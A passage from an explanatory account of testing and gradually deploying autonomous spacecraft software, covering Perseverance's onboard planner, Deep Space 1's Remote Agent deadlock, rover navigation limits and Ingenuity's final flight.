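These records replaced formal Monte Carlo testing, in which engineers run a plan many times while varying conditions at random. Reich and Chien say such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing, when nobody had real data from the site. Flown plans are better evidence of ordinary work than invented ones, but these covered only five hundred sols, about three-quarters of a Martian year, and people wrote them for a rover that kept to a timetable. The tests of single capabilities had to cover what was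 missing from the records.

### Four places to test

The team used four test venues. Each step down this table replaces more simulation with real equipment.

| Venue | What is real | What is simulated | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | The other flight software, computer, battery, temperatures, mechanisms and instruments | Trying out test cases quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | The computer, battery, temperatures, mechanisms and instruments | Most of the formal tests |
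| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and flight computer | The battery, temperatures, mechanisms and instruments | Speed of the software, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly complete duplicate rover | None of these parts | Driving, imaging and other full activities |

The faster test venues are easier to share because several people can run copies at once. There is only one duplicate rover, and it runs in real time, so the team kept it for questions that needed real hardware. Even the duplicate doesn't fully reproduce conditions on Mars, because it weighs more than two and a half times as much on Earth as it would there.

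### A worked example: when one activity depends on another

One group of tests covered conditions between activities. Operators may want pictures after a drive, for example, but they have to decide whether the rover should still take them if the drive fails. The first release gives them three conditions for an earlier activity:

- COMPLETED WITH SUCCESS means that it ran and succeeded.
- FINISHED means that it ran and ended, successfully or not.
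- FINISHED or NOT SCHEDULED also allows for an activity that the planner never managed to fit in.

Parjan and Gaines describe a test with a chain of four activities, in which B depends on A, C on B, and D on C. The engineers made B run so long that C no longer had time to start, although D still had time. They ran the chain under two of the conditions.

| Activity | With FINISHED | With FINISHED or NOT SCHEDULED |
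|---|---|---|
| A | Runs | Runs |
| B | Runs late | Runs late |
| C | Dropped | Dropped |
| D | Dropped | Runs |

The rover should skip D if D needs something that C produces, but if D is a routine picture, skipping it wastes the opportunity. The test showed that the software follows the condition exactly, so operators can predict what their choice will do.

Another test copied the way the driving team planned to arrange its activities. C could run only if A succeeded and B finished. D could run if C had finished or the planner hadn't scheduled C, and E depended on D in the same way. When an engineer sent a command that made A fail, the planner removed C from the schedule, and D and E still ran. This structure prevents one failure from cancelling the rest of the sol's activities and keeps D and E from starting before C while C could still run.

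The engineers also tested a condition that named a nonexistent activity, X. If B may run only when X is "not scheduled", the planner treats the condition as false and doesn't run B, although a person might expect it to run because nobody has scheduled X. The planner applies this rule to any activity missing from both the current plan and the last two active ones. A typing error in a plan is therefore more likely to prevent an activity from running than to start one at the wrong time.

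### What the tests found

Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. For some, programmers changed the software and engineers repeated the test that had exposed the problem. For others, the team wrote a flight rule telling operators to avoid the situation that caused the problem. A flight rule is quicker to introduce than a software change, but it leaves the fault in place, and either people must remember the rule or ground software must enforce it.

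Heating caused several of the most serious problems. A motor needs longer to warm up early in the morning than at noon, two activities may share the same heater, and the rover may enter sleep mode partway through heating. If the planner rebuilds the schedule after heating has started, it also has to calculate how much of the heat is still useful.

Some problems got past the tests and appeared later, on Mars. Reich and Chien count six in-flight anomalies by early 2025, compared with 59 problem reports from testing, and none of the six made operators go back to master sequences. Gaines says that two made the rover lose an activity. One of these happened when a plan arrived by an unusual radio route and exposed a flaw that made the planner reject the whole file. That is a modest failure rate for 257 plans, partly because of the tests. When something looks odd, engineers can rerun the planner's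 code on Earth from the starting conditions that the rover recorded and see each step that led to its decision.

### Remote Agent and the missed deadlock

Even long testing can miss a fault that depends on a tiny difference in timing. This happened in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe built to test 12 new technologies. Operators gave Remote Agent goals, and it worked out the commands itself. It planned turns, took pictures of asteroids for navigation and ran the ion engine, which pushes the spacecraft gently for long periods. One part of Remote Agent made plans, another carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

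In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) compare their testing method to a pyramid. They tested hundreds of variations on cheap simulators, six likely or serious failures on a better one, and mostly normal operations on the most realistic equipment, where ten tests took four weeks. The cheap simulators exposed more than 800 bugs in six months.

Some of the team's assumptions were wrong. When they tested the planning software, for example, they assumed that the spacecraft would never take more than 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take over an hour. Engineers discovered this and other weaknesses late, so they redesigned the experiment to avoid the difficult cases. They also worked out 25 moments at which the structure of a new plan would change, and tested 88 starting times at or around them. These tests revealed two more bugs and showed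 that the software would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for such failures.

Managers also became less willing to accept repairs as the flight approached. They refused 18 of 66 requested changes, including six of the last ten. Every repair would have altered software that had already passed its tests, and there was no longer time to repeat those tests. It was often safer to leave a known bug alone and keep the spacecraft away from the situation that triggered it.

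The most important protection was a separate program in the spacecraft's ordinary software, which carried all of Remote Agent's messages and could cut it off. A single command, from the ground or from fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. Nayak and colleagues say this helped persuade the mission's managers that controllers could easily recover the spacecraft.

Remote Agent took over on Monday, May 17. By about 7:00 on Tuesday morning in California, controllers could see that it hadn't commanded the ion engine to stop when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy, but the part of Remote Agent that carried out plans was stuck.

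Two of its tasks were waiting for each other, which programmers call a deadlock. It happened in four steps.

1. One task checked whether a new message had arrived. None had, so it prepared to wait.
2. The message arrived just after the check and just before the wait began.
3. The task missed it and started waiting for a message that had already come.
4. The other task wouldn't send another message until it heard from the first, so neither could continue.

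The repair is to make the check and the start of the wait a single uninterruptible step. The fault had never appeared on the ground, despite thousands of chances. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that over 300 hours of system tests at JPL had missed it.

### How the ground team responded

Remote Agent could still accept simple commands, so the controllers used these to collect information about the fault before ending the experiment. The experiment had met about 70% of its objectives by then. The team found the cause by late that afternoon and soon had a repair ready.

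The mission's managers decided not to send the fix for the deadlock bug because nobody had tested it enough. They agreed instead to a new six-hour experiment, which the team designed and tested in about ten hours overnight. It ran on Friday with the bug still in the software. Managers thought the bug was very unlikely to reappear in so short a run, although the same ground tests had suggested that it wouldn't appear the first time. They had better protection in a tested procedure for continuing if the bug reappeared, and they could still switch Remote Agent off.

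The second run also had a problem when supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly responded by stopping the start-up. Its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state, but the difference turned out to be harmless. Remote Agent then handled the remaining simulated failures. In the last one, according to SpaceDaily, it switched to another set of thrusters after finding a thruster stuck off.

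Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, reports that the Remote Agent experiment met 100% of its objectives. This means Remote Agent had shown each listed ability at some point across two runs, but not yet that it could run a spacecraft for weeks without supervision.

### What model checking had already found

Two years before the flight, NASA researchers had found the same kind of mistake in another part of Remote Agent. They used model checking, in which a program explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software, whereas an ordinary test run covers only the order that occurs during that run.

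The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. They then used a checker to test whether statements such as "a task releases all its locks before it ends" were always true. (A lock stops two tasks from changing the same thing at once.) The checker explored up to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less and found five errors. In one, a task could miss a message that arrived after it checked for messages but before it started waiting for one. Building the model took 12 person-weeks.

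After the deadlock in flight, the group spent a weekend trying to find its cause without help from the Remote Agent team. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled them without being told where the suspected error was, and by Sunday the checker had found the deadlock. The group knew that the fault involved communication between two parts of the software, and some members recognised the pattern from a check in 1997. That check had found the same pattern in different code, and it ended before programmers wrote the part that failed in flight, so Pecheur's later claim that verification had found the bug two years earlier is a little generous.

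Even so, there is a strong case for using model checking to find this sort of fault. More hours on the testbed might never have produced the timing that triggered it, whereas the checker was certain to reach that timing if the model included the right code. Its weakness is that it can't check anything people leave out of the model to keep it small. Perseverance's programmers used model checking and automatic code analysis as well as ordinary tests.

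### Testing wheels on sand and slopes

Mechanical tests have a different limit, because terrain is harder to reproduce than software. For Curiosity, JPL built a stripped-down test rover called Scarecrow, light enough to press on the ground on Earth about as hard as Curiosity does on Mars. In 2012, engineers drove it over the Dumont Dunes in the Mojave Desert to measure how its wheels slipped on different slopes. But the sand itself weighs more than it would on Mars, so its grains may pack and slide differently.

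These results shaped Perseverance's software years later. Maimone and colleagues explain that AutoNav's original tilt limit of 16 degrees came from Scarecrow's worst performance on pure sand. A limit based on the worst surface protects the rover on sand but can stop it needlessly on firm rock. The original limit suited almost all of the crater floor, but for about two months in 2024, steeper or rockier ground made autonomous driving impossible. Engineers later raised the limit after running Monte Carlo studies.

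Desert trials can also test the operators and the communication link. In 1997, Carnegie Mellon University's Nomad rover travelled more than 200 kilometres through Chile's Atacama Desert while operators in the United States directed it. They had to understand the terrain from the pictures the rover sent, as they would with a rover on another world. Someone at the site could help if the rover got stuck, so a desert trial is a poor test of how serious a mistake would be on a real mission.

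### Testing motors for a longer life

Engineers designed Perseverance to drive 20 kilometres, and originally tested its wheel motors to twice that distance. By December 2025 the rover had driven more than 42 kilometres, further than those tests had gone. NASA also wanted it to keep working for at least another decade, in case a later mission came to collect its samples.

The team therefore tested the motors again, this time to 150 kilometres, and approved them for a life of 100 kilometres. The safety margin is smaller than before because the team tested the motors to one and a half times the planned distance instead of twice. The new tests still give much better evidence than assuming that a healthy rover will stay healthy.

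The work also showed that the rover was using the brakes on its driving and steering motors on Mars much more than engineers had assumed in their original model. A motor can pass a long test and still wear out early if the test doesn't match its actual use.

The brakes have teeth, and a motor can shift slightly between them overnight. When the rover woke, its software had no exact reading of the motor's position. It applied power while the brake was releasing, which could turn the motor and scrape the teeth against each other. Engineers changed the start-up so that the motor's own electrical resistance to turning holds it still until the brake is clear. They use this procedure only for the first movement after the rover wakes, when it is normally parked somewhere safe, because the weaker hold might let a wheel roll if the rover were on a steep slope or had a wheel resting on a rock. The rover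 first tried the new procedure on September 4, 2025.

Many kinds of test rely on the same duplicate rover on Earth, so testing the motors delayed other teams' tests. Engineers had taken some of those motors from the duplicate, which then couldn't drive. It returned to use in March 2025 with its two middle wheels rolling freely, but the team ran out of time to check all the driving changes in a new software release. Managers installed the release in August and kept the untested features switched off.

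Some faults appear only after the hardware has spent years on Mars. Perseverance matches its pictures to an orbital map using a commercial processor that isn't protected against radiation. In 2025, engineers tested the processor's memory on Mars and found at least 46 cells that couldn't reliably hold a value, with more errors at higher temperatures. They wrote software to avoid the bad cells. The rover also requires two position calculations to agree, which helps catch errors from any bad cells that remain. In February 2026, a memory error still stopped the first attempt at the calculation, so the rover had to run it twice more.

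## Finding out what the robot cannot do

Engineers discover some of a robot's limits only when the robot reaches them, and even experienced planners can guess wrong about where that will happen. In 2023, Perseverance's planners expected trouble in an area with more boulders than AutoNav had ever faced, but the rover crossed it easily (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*). A year later, the planners expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be simple. It looked like ground that two rovers had already crossed, but the soil was so loose that drive after drive ended early.

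### Limits that tests can miss

AutoNav's map can't show soft soil or how much of a rock is buried. On sols 896 and 897, Perseverance's steering motors stalled when its wheels pushed against what looked like small rocks. Engineers and scientists concluded that these were the tips of much larger rocks held firmly underground, where no camera could have seen them in advance.

Equipment can also give false readings outside the conditions in which engineers tested it. On sol 521, Perseverance's arm stopped in mid-air because a sensor near its tool head had measured an unexpected load of 93 newtons. A reading like that normally means the arm has hit something, but pictures showed nothing near it. The sensor was at −75 °C, 15 degrees colder than the lowest temperature at which engineers had calibrated it. It was also much colder than the tools beside it, and its readings had drifted since the calibration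 in 2019.

The team recalibrated the sensor on Mars, using measurements at temperatures down to −70 °C, which was still five degrees warmer than on the day of the fault. When the engineers applied the new calibration to the sol 521 readings, the calculated loads were well within the limits.

Robots lose abilities as they age. In January 2024 the focusing mechanism failed on SHERLOC, an instrument that the Perseverance rover carries on its arm to look for minerals and organic compounds. Operators now focus it by moving the arm, which must hold the instrument within about half a millimetre of the right distance.

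Finally, visual odometry can fail on smooth, uniform soil because the camera has nothing to track. This can happen even when the camera works perfectly and the soil is easy to drive on.

### Seventy-five metres near Lookout Hill

In late November 2024, Perseverance was approaching Lookout Hill, the highest point on its route over the rim of Jezero Crater. NASA's *Looking Out for ‘Lookout Hill’* reports that soil covered most of the way there, with few rocky outcrops. The ground was firm and the wheels were gripping well again. But on a stretch of about 75 metres that took three drives to cross, visual odometry repeatedly failed to find and follow enough features. The failures ended the drives on sols 1339 and 1342.

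Achenbach's *Mars rover drivers face a steep and slippery slog* describes how planners prepared three days of commands before the Thanksgiving holiday, hoping the rover would cover more than 600 metres. The rover would normally stop after ten visual odometry faults. Because the ground was so bland, it might reach that number quickly, so the planners considered raising the limit to 20.

Evan Graser, one of the route planners, pointed out that the rover might be on a steeper hill with more slip. The objection was serious because the rover can't measure slip without visual odometry, so it can't tell whether it is moving forward or digging itself in. After discussing the risk, the planners, including Graser, agreed to allow 20 faults.

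The rover stopped after about 50 metres, almost certainly on the sol 1342 drive, which Maimone and colleagues say ended after 21 failures in 50 metres. The higher limit had gained the team little distance, but the rover was safe and could wait for new instructions.

### How the average hid the problem

From the start of the mission to December 2025, visual odometry succeeded 99.83% of the time. The short stretch near Lookout Hill accounted for 34 failures, or 42% of the total. These figures and the 42.3 kilometres the rover had driven are enough to estimate the failure rate there.

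- Total failures: 34 ÷ 0.42 = about 81
- Total updates: 81 ÷ 0.0017 = about 48,000
- Distance per update: 42,300 metres ÷ 48,000 = about 0.9 metres
- Updates in the bland stretch: 75 ÷ 0.9 = about 83
- Failure rate in that stretch: 34 ÷ 83 = about 41%

This estimate assumes that the rover spaced its updates evenly throughout the mission, but the sol 1342 drive gives a similar rate. At one update every 0.9 metres, 21 failures in 50 metres is about 38%.

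The mission average was about one failure every 520 metres. A planner who relied on it would have put the chance of any failure in the next 75 metres at about one in seven, but the rover had 34 failures in that distance.

Without the bland stretch, the mission's success rate rises only to about 99.90%. The average barely changes because the rover spent so little of its journey on such ground. For the same reason, a high average is a poor guide to what will happen when the ground changes. Failures caused by the terrain come in clusters, since one bland patch of soil is usually next to another.

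A more useful forecast would start with the last few drives and pictures of the ground ahead. After sol 1339, the planners had a recent failure and a view of more soil like that where it happened. Both were better evidence than thousands of successful updates among rocks.

### One success every 20 metres

For the test on sol 1347, in early December, the rover planners replaced the standard protection against visual odometry failures with their own check in the drive commands. This check let the rover continue as long as visual odometry succeeded at least once every 20 metres.

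They thought this was safe for two reasons. According to the rover's mechanical design specifications, it can still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The ground had also been firm during the previous drives, so the wheels were unlikely to sink.

The new check tested for the actual danger, the rover getting stuck, more directly than a count of failures did. On sol 1342, by the estimate above, visual odometry succeeded on more than 30 updates before the 21st failure ended the drive. Those successes were evidence that the rover was moving, but they didn't reset the count. Under the new rule, each success confirmed that the rover wasn't stuck and allowed it to go further.

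The rule also increased the risk in one respect, because the rover could now drive up to 20 metres without measuring slip. A specification describes what the designers expected, so it is weaker evidence than a rover that has actually dug itself out. The planners' second reason was therefore essential, since the same commands would have been much harder to justify on loose sand, where rovers have become stuck.

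Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres of the drive, until the rover reached ground with more features and the software worked normally again. The operators had got the rover across without repairing anything, by deciding which check they could skip and for how far.

### Ingenuity's last flight

A rover that loses track of its movement can stop where it is, but a helicopter has to land, and to land safely it has to know how fast it is moving sideways. Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, measured this by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera.

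Engineers designed the system for flat, pebbly ground and no more than five test flights. Ingenuity made 72 flights in almost three years, and the last few took it over steep sand ripples with very little texture. On Flight 70, in December 2023, it flew over the widest stretch of such ground it had yet crossed, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024).

The next two flights showed how little margin was left. SpaceNews reports from the investigators' briefing that the navigation system began to have difficulty on Flight 70, although it still performed within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71, the problem triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down at a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, and ploughed through the sand. It didn't appear to be damaged.

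JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes the sequence of events in Flight 72, a short vertical hop on January 18, 2024, to check the helicopter and photograph its surroundings.

1. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures.
2. It began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track.
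3. By 32 seconds it was on the ground, and communication had stopped.

Photographs of the site suggest that the helicopter was moving sideways at high speed when it landed. It probably also came down on the steepest slope of any of its flights, as its first pilot, Håvard Grip, says in CBS News' *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*. Most likely, the impact tipped the helicopter so sharply that its spinning blades bent beyond their limits. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The resulting vibration tore the rest of one blade off at the root, and a surge in power demand cut communications.

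Engineers first suspected that the blades had hit the ground. Structural analysis led them to drop that explanation, but they had too little data to settle every detail. Fatigue that had built up in the blades over time, or hidden damage from Flight 71, may have made them break just before landing. The investigators are more confident about the root cause, which was poor navigation over ground with few visual features, possibly made worse by the slope.

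Ingenuity had some protection against bad camera data because it stopped using the camera just before landing, when engineers expected the rotors to blow up dust. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* credits this safeguard with helping Ingenuity land after a navigation fault on Flight 6. On Flight 72, however, the helicopter lost track of features on the ground about 12 seconds before touchdown, so its speed estimate was probably already wrong when it reached the point where it normally ignored the camera.

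Nobody on Earth could have taken control of Ingenuity during the flight, because it lasted 32 seconds, far less than a radio signal takes to reach Earth. People could decide only between flights whether it should fly again.

In The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity*, a manager at AeroVironment, which helped build the helicopter, recalls asking colleagues earlier whether it should retire safely or keep flying until it met something it couldn't do. Most wanted to keep flying. That was reasonable for an experiment that had long since met its goals, but it would be reckless for a rover carrying irreplaceable samples. Caution was also less useful after Flight 71, because the helicopter was standing among sand ripples and could leave only by flying over them.

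### Faulty memory in a borrowed processor

Small errors in Perseverance's visual odometry add up over a long drive, and the rover's estimate of its position can be wrong by as much as 35 metres. Its software therefore enlarges every keep-out zone by the amount of the uncertainty. According to NASA, this can narrow a safe corridor by tens of metres. Eventually AutoNav finds no way through and the drive ends, even if the real path is clear.

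In global localization, the rover matches its own pictures to an orbital map to reduce the uncertainty in its position without waiting for operators. The calculation would take hours on the main computers, so engineers assigned it to the unprotected commercial processor that the rover carried to communicate with Ingenuity. This processor is more than 20 times faster, but its memory can't correct its own errors.

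*A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first faults appeared. Engineers initially ran the system without letting it change the rover's position. In December 2024, an image failed to reach the processor intact, and they suspected that radiation had changed a single bit. When they tried again in January 2025, all the files arrived and both runs of the calculation found the right place, but the two answers differed by one millimetre.

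Both runs had used the same pictures and the same program, so their answers should have been identical. They differed by a millimetre, which is too little to matter to a rover the size of a car, but the rover's software required an exact match and rejected them. Small random errors also turned up in later runs, which pointed to permanent damage in the memory.

This kind of memory stores each 1 as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip renews it, usually every 64 milliseconds. Years of radiation can create what engineers call weak bits, cells that leak so fast that a 1 turns into a 0 before the chip renews it.

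The team looked for weak bits by filling a gigabyte of memory with known patterns, waiting for up to 30 seconds and reading the patterns back. The first test, in June 2025, found 15 weak bits, and two more tests in the following weeks found 20 and 27. Many were in the same places each time. The team eventually identified at least 46, although JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) gives about 25, which is closer to the number found in a single test.

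The repair was a program that reserves the damaged parts of the memory so that the localization program can't use them. In its first trial, in August 2025, the program isolated 29 blocks of memory in one run, and later tests found no errors in the rest. The other two runs ended when the rover marked the processor as faulty. Engineers reduced the amount of memory that the program tried to reserve, and the next three runs worked.

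Isolating the known weak bits wasn't enough because new ones kept appearing, so the team also relaxed the requirement for an exact match. The rover still runs the calculation at least twice, but it now accepts the result if the positions and the estimated uncertainty agree to within ten centimetres. Most weak bits affect only the brightness of a few pixels and shift the calculated position by less than a centimetre. The finest detail in the orbital pictures is about 25 centimetres across, so the new tolerance reduces accuracy only slightly.

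Two runs on the same damaged processor could make the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate computers. The rover therefore restarts the processor between runs to clear its memory, and one of the main computers compares the answers. Other checks reject a result if it would change the rover's estimated position too much or if the pictures match the map poorly.

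On February 2, 2026, the rover used the complete system after an autonomous drive. A damaged image file stopped the first attempt, but two later runs agreed. The rover corrected its estimated position by 1.27 metres and reduced the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5. Two weeks later, after a human-planned drive, it corrected its estimated position by 35 centimetres with no memory errors.

JPL says that Perseverance can now drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth, partly because the method found the right position in tests at all 264 of the rover's earlier stops. That is a strong result, but like the average for visual odometry, it covers only ground where the rover had already been. The February 2 drive ended on fairly featureless ground, which is encouraging. People also have to choose a suitable map and send it to the rover before it enters a new region.

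### Turning a limit into an instruction

Once people have found a limit, they have to make sure the next plan accounts for it. If the danger is in a particular place, they can mark that place as a keep-out zone. They do the same for the arm on a much smaller scale. In February 2025, scientists wanted SHERLOC to examine the powder around a hole the rover had drilled. The operators ruled out any target within 12.7 millimetres of the hole's edge, because a camera might have measured the distance to the wrong surface there and left SHERLOC out of focus.

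When a type of command is dangerous, the team can write a flight rule or change how it plans. After buried rocks stalled the steering motors, planners ordered fewer turns on the spot and shorter drives until the rover had left that ground. These changes need no new software, but they depend on people recognising the same conditions if they recur.

Operators can make the software apply the limit automatically by setting a parameter, a number that the software reads. During the two months in 2024 when AutoNav couldn't handle the steeper, rockier ground, people planned 35 drives that averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for autonomous drives. The team raised AutoNav's tilt limit from 16 degrees to 20 and reduced the minimum clearance under the rover's body from 25 centimetres to 20. When the rover began climbing to the crater rim and two more drives stopped short, the team ran thousands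 of simulations and raised the tilt limit again, to 24 degrees.

A separate check stops the rover if its measured tilt reaches 25 degrees, and the team did not change that limit. The margin between the maximum tilt AutoNav may plan for and the tilt that stops the rover has therefore shrunk from nine degrees to one. Verma and colleagues report that AutoNav no longer failed to find paths after the change, although slip still ended some drives early.

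The team also replaced AutoNav's single mission-wide table for predicting slip at different angles with several tables. Planners choose the one that best fits what the rover has just measured on similar ground nearby. This applies the lesson of Lookout Hill to a different problem by giving recent local evidence more weight than the average.

Each of Perseverance's driving and steering motors is allowed only five "hard-brake" events in its lifetime, in which the brake closes while the motor is still turning too fast. One steering motor had three within 156 sols, so the team stopped driving the rover until it had found the cause. Engineers changed nine parameters so that the software would slow a struggling motor in a controlled way before it stalled, and the hard braking stopped.

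Months later, the steering motors began to stop with high current readings on easy ground with nothing blocking the wheels. Maimone and colleagues traced this to the earlier repair, which had left the software unable to track a motor's position after releasing it. The engineers fixed this by changing another parameter so that the software kept monitoring the motors for 120 seconds.

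## Handing control to new software in stages

JPL gave Perseverance's On Board Planner control a little at a time and trained the operators alongside, an approach that Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, calls "crawl, walk, run". The planner would decide when the rover slept, when it heated its motors and when each activity began. JPL introduced it gradually because the mission was already working well, and a much smaller change, to a few motor settings, had caused a new fault months later.

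The engineers had hoped to start using the planner within 90 days of landing, but they needed more than two and a half years. JPL paused the project in April 2020 and resumed it in May 2022, according to Moffi and colleagues' timeline. More basic tools also needed work. Four months before landing, packaging one set of commands for transmission still took more than two hours, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The delay gave the mission hundreds of sols of experience and a proven way of running the rover, but it also meant that JPL had to change how everyone worked without interrupting the science.

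### Three trials on Mars

Between May and July 2023, the planner controlled Perseverance in three trials, which the mission called first-time activities.

1. For about 30 minutes, it ran dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. It scheduled them, started some early or late and aborted any that ran too long. The trial also included deactivating the planner's plan.
2. It ran more dummy activities, but now it also put the rover to sleep, woke it up and worked around communication windows. It heated selected devices, both while the rover was awake and while it slept.
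3. It controlled the rover for an entire sol of real engineering and science work.

In the first half hour, engineers sensibly tested a way to end the planner's control before letting it put the rover to sleep. A scheduling mistake at that point would have wasted a little time, but the same mistake during real work might have left the arm or an instrument in the wrong state.

Most of the earlier tests had used simulated hardware, so the trials also tested whether the earlier results held on the real rover. Waldram reports that all three trials succeeded. Engineers had prepared the plans well in advance and then added them to the normal process, so the trials didn't show that an ordinary team could write such a plan in one shift.

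### Teaching the operators

The mission held seven tabletop exercises between April and September 2023. Teams built plans with the ground scheduling tools but didn't run them on the rover's software. In the first exercise, they practised writing constraints for three types of plan. In a June exercise, they produced a three-sol plan with activities for most of the instruments.

On August 10, the team practised changing from the new mode to the old one and back again. If they had rehearsed only the move to the new mode, they would have had to work out the return under pressure, probably after something had gone wrong. Two more exercises on September 7 covered a sol of rock sampling and how to turn the new kind of plan into command sequences.

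Over 150 staff attended "flight school" in July, a course of seven live sessions with more than ten hours of material. It covered planning, commanding, reading the results and dealing with anomalies. The mission recorded the sessions for people who joined later.

Scientists worried that the planner would interfere with their observations. From February to May 2023, its developers met the instrument teams every week to discuss what would change. They explained that the planner couldn't change what an observation contained and could move it only within the hours that scientists allowed, so a team that needed a picture at exactly noon could still get it then.

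Experienced operators also had to unlearn some expectations. A person scheduling a cold morning might delay an activity to save heating energy, but the planner usually starts it as early as the plan permits. Hazelrig and colleagues say the team trained people to expect this about nine times out of ten, even when it wasted energy. This training was more useful than presenting the software as clever, because operators who can predict an odd but harmless choice are less likely to mistake it for a fault and more likely to notice a real one.

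### The August readiness test

The mission had already run two smaller rehearsals on the duplicate rover in 2022. The July rehearsal used mostly cameras and other remote instruments. The November rehearsal added a drive with AutoNav, the first drive under the planner's control, and a second planning session based on the results.

The full operational readiness test ran from August 2 to 14, 2023. Teams used their normal tools, procedures and shift lengths, with the duplicate rover standing in for Perseverance. They planned a sol, ran it on the duplicate and used the data it returned to plan the next one. Waldram says Mars surface teams at JPL rarely, if ever, attempt such a test during a working mission. The teams still had to command Perseverance, so people did the extra planning on their days off.

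The test had 19 objectives for the process, the rover's activities and the training. The teams met 18 and partly met the other, which was to control heating during the handover from one plan to the next. This shortfall was worrying because heating had caused several of the worst problems in earlier tests. But the planner ran on top of the rover's existing temperature monitors and other fault protection, so a problem was more likely to lose the rover an activity than to damage its hardware. Going ahead was a reasonable risk, provided that people watched the heating closely.

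### A specialist in the room

For about the first six months, each planning team had a specialist called the On Board Planner (OBP) Chair. The chair helped check new plans before transmission and interpret the data that came back. One duty was to reconstruct what the rover had done and when, which the timetable had largely set in advance under the old system.

Shreya Parjan, one of the engineers who had tested the planner, also served as a chair, so operators using the software for the first time worked beside someone who had seen it fail in simulation. The mission team planned the job to be temporary and gradually passed its duties to existing engineering roles. The job was a good way to cover the gap between ten hours of training and real familiarity, and its planned end date kept the team from relying on a few experts indefinitely.

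### First shift the times, then the order

On August 25, 2023, operators began constraint-based planning, in which they state when an activity may run and what it depends on. Their planning tool could produce plans whether or not the new planner controlled the rover's schedule, so they had six weeks to practise before the planner took over on October 5.

The first release could start activities early or late and let them take more or less time, but it kept them in the order that people had chosen. The second release could also change the order, within limits that operators set, and add optional activities if the rover had time and power to spare.

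Suppose a drive is planned to end at 13:00, followed by pictures and then a weather measurement, but it ends at 12:20. With the first release, the rover could take the pictures and the measurement early and then go to sleep. With the second, it could make the weather measurement first if the camera was still too cold, or use the extra 40 minutes to film dust devils. Because the first release kept activities in a fixed order, operators could more easily compare the results with the plan while they were still learning.

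The first release's restrictions also wasted some of the benefit, because the rover saved energy by sleeping sooner but couldn't add work to use that energy on the same sol. Parjan and Gaines report that about 20% of the savings was wasted early on because the battery had reached its charge limit. Once operators trusted the planner, removing those restrictions became the team's main priority.

Engineers tested the second release while the first was in use, and the mission had all the capabilities it wanted by May 2024. They had added one feature earlier than planned after rehearsals showed that plans for several sols needed more activities than expected. The rover's slow processor could have taken too long to schedule a long list, so the planner now considers a limited number of activities at a time and takes more from a waiting list as it finishes them.

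The second release also allowed longer drives. A drive can start as soon as earlier work has ended and the motors are warm, then continue until a set time of day. Planners can't schedule a drive that would take the predicted battery charge below 40%, but the real charge is usually higher than predicted, so they can allow a longer drive and write a command that ends it if the battery runs low.

Planners leave optional activities out of the energy forecast because the rover can skip them. However, an informal analysis in *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) found that, over more than 300 sols, the rover carried out 96% of them. Operators therefore have to check an optional activity as carefully as a compulsory one.

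### Features that stayed off

The team had planned a third release that would have let the planner pause activities for communication passes and do more with the instruments on the arm. The goal was a five-hour planning shift. Moffi and colleagues say the simpler version saved enough time and energy to meet the mission's objectives, so the third release never came out. Waldram lists six features that the mission hasn't switched on and doesn't intend to.

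| Feature | What the planner could have done with it |
|---|---|
| Data-volume limits | Check whether there was room for an activity's data before adding it |
| Expanding activities | Lengthen an activity to use spare time |
| Preferred times | Aim for the best time within the permitted hours |
| Complex conditions | Handle more complicated combinations of conditions between activities |
| Pausing for relay passes | Interrupt an activity for a communication pass and continue it afterwards |
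| Switch groups | Choose between versions of an activity according to the resources left |

The reasons for leaving features off varied, but in each case the benefit didn't justify the extra testing, new procedures and rehearsals. Hazelrig and colleagues describe ranking 16 capabilities by the time and energy each would save and the science it would add. Automatic waking and sleeping came first and automatic heating second. Preferred times came eighth, switch groups eleventh, expanding activities twelfth and pausing thirteenth. Leaving a feature off also gave operators one less behaviour to learn and predict, an advantage that is easy to undervalue once the software is written.

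For some hardware, even the first release gave the planner too much freedom. Turning the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which can disturb its force measurements or trigger fault protection. Operators therefore keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, although the planner would normally let it sleep between them. SHERLOC, the mineral-mapping instrument, tolerates flexible heating poorly because its safe temperature range is so narrow.

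### Whether to keep the old mode

Before the changeover, a working group listed every job that operators could do with the old master sequences and looked for any that the new system couldn't handle. If even one routine job had needed the old mode, the mission would have had to maintain both indefinitely.

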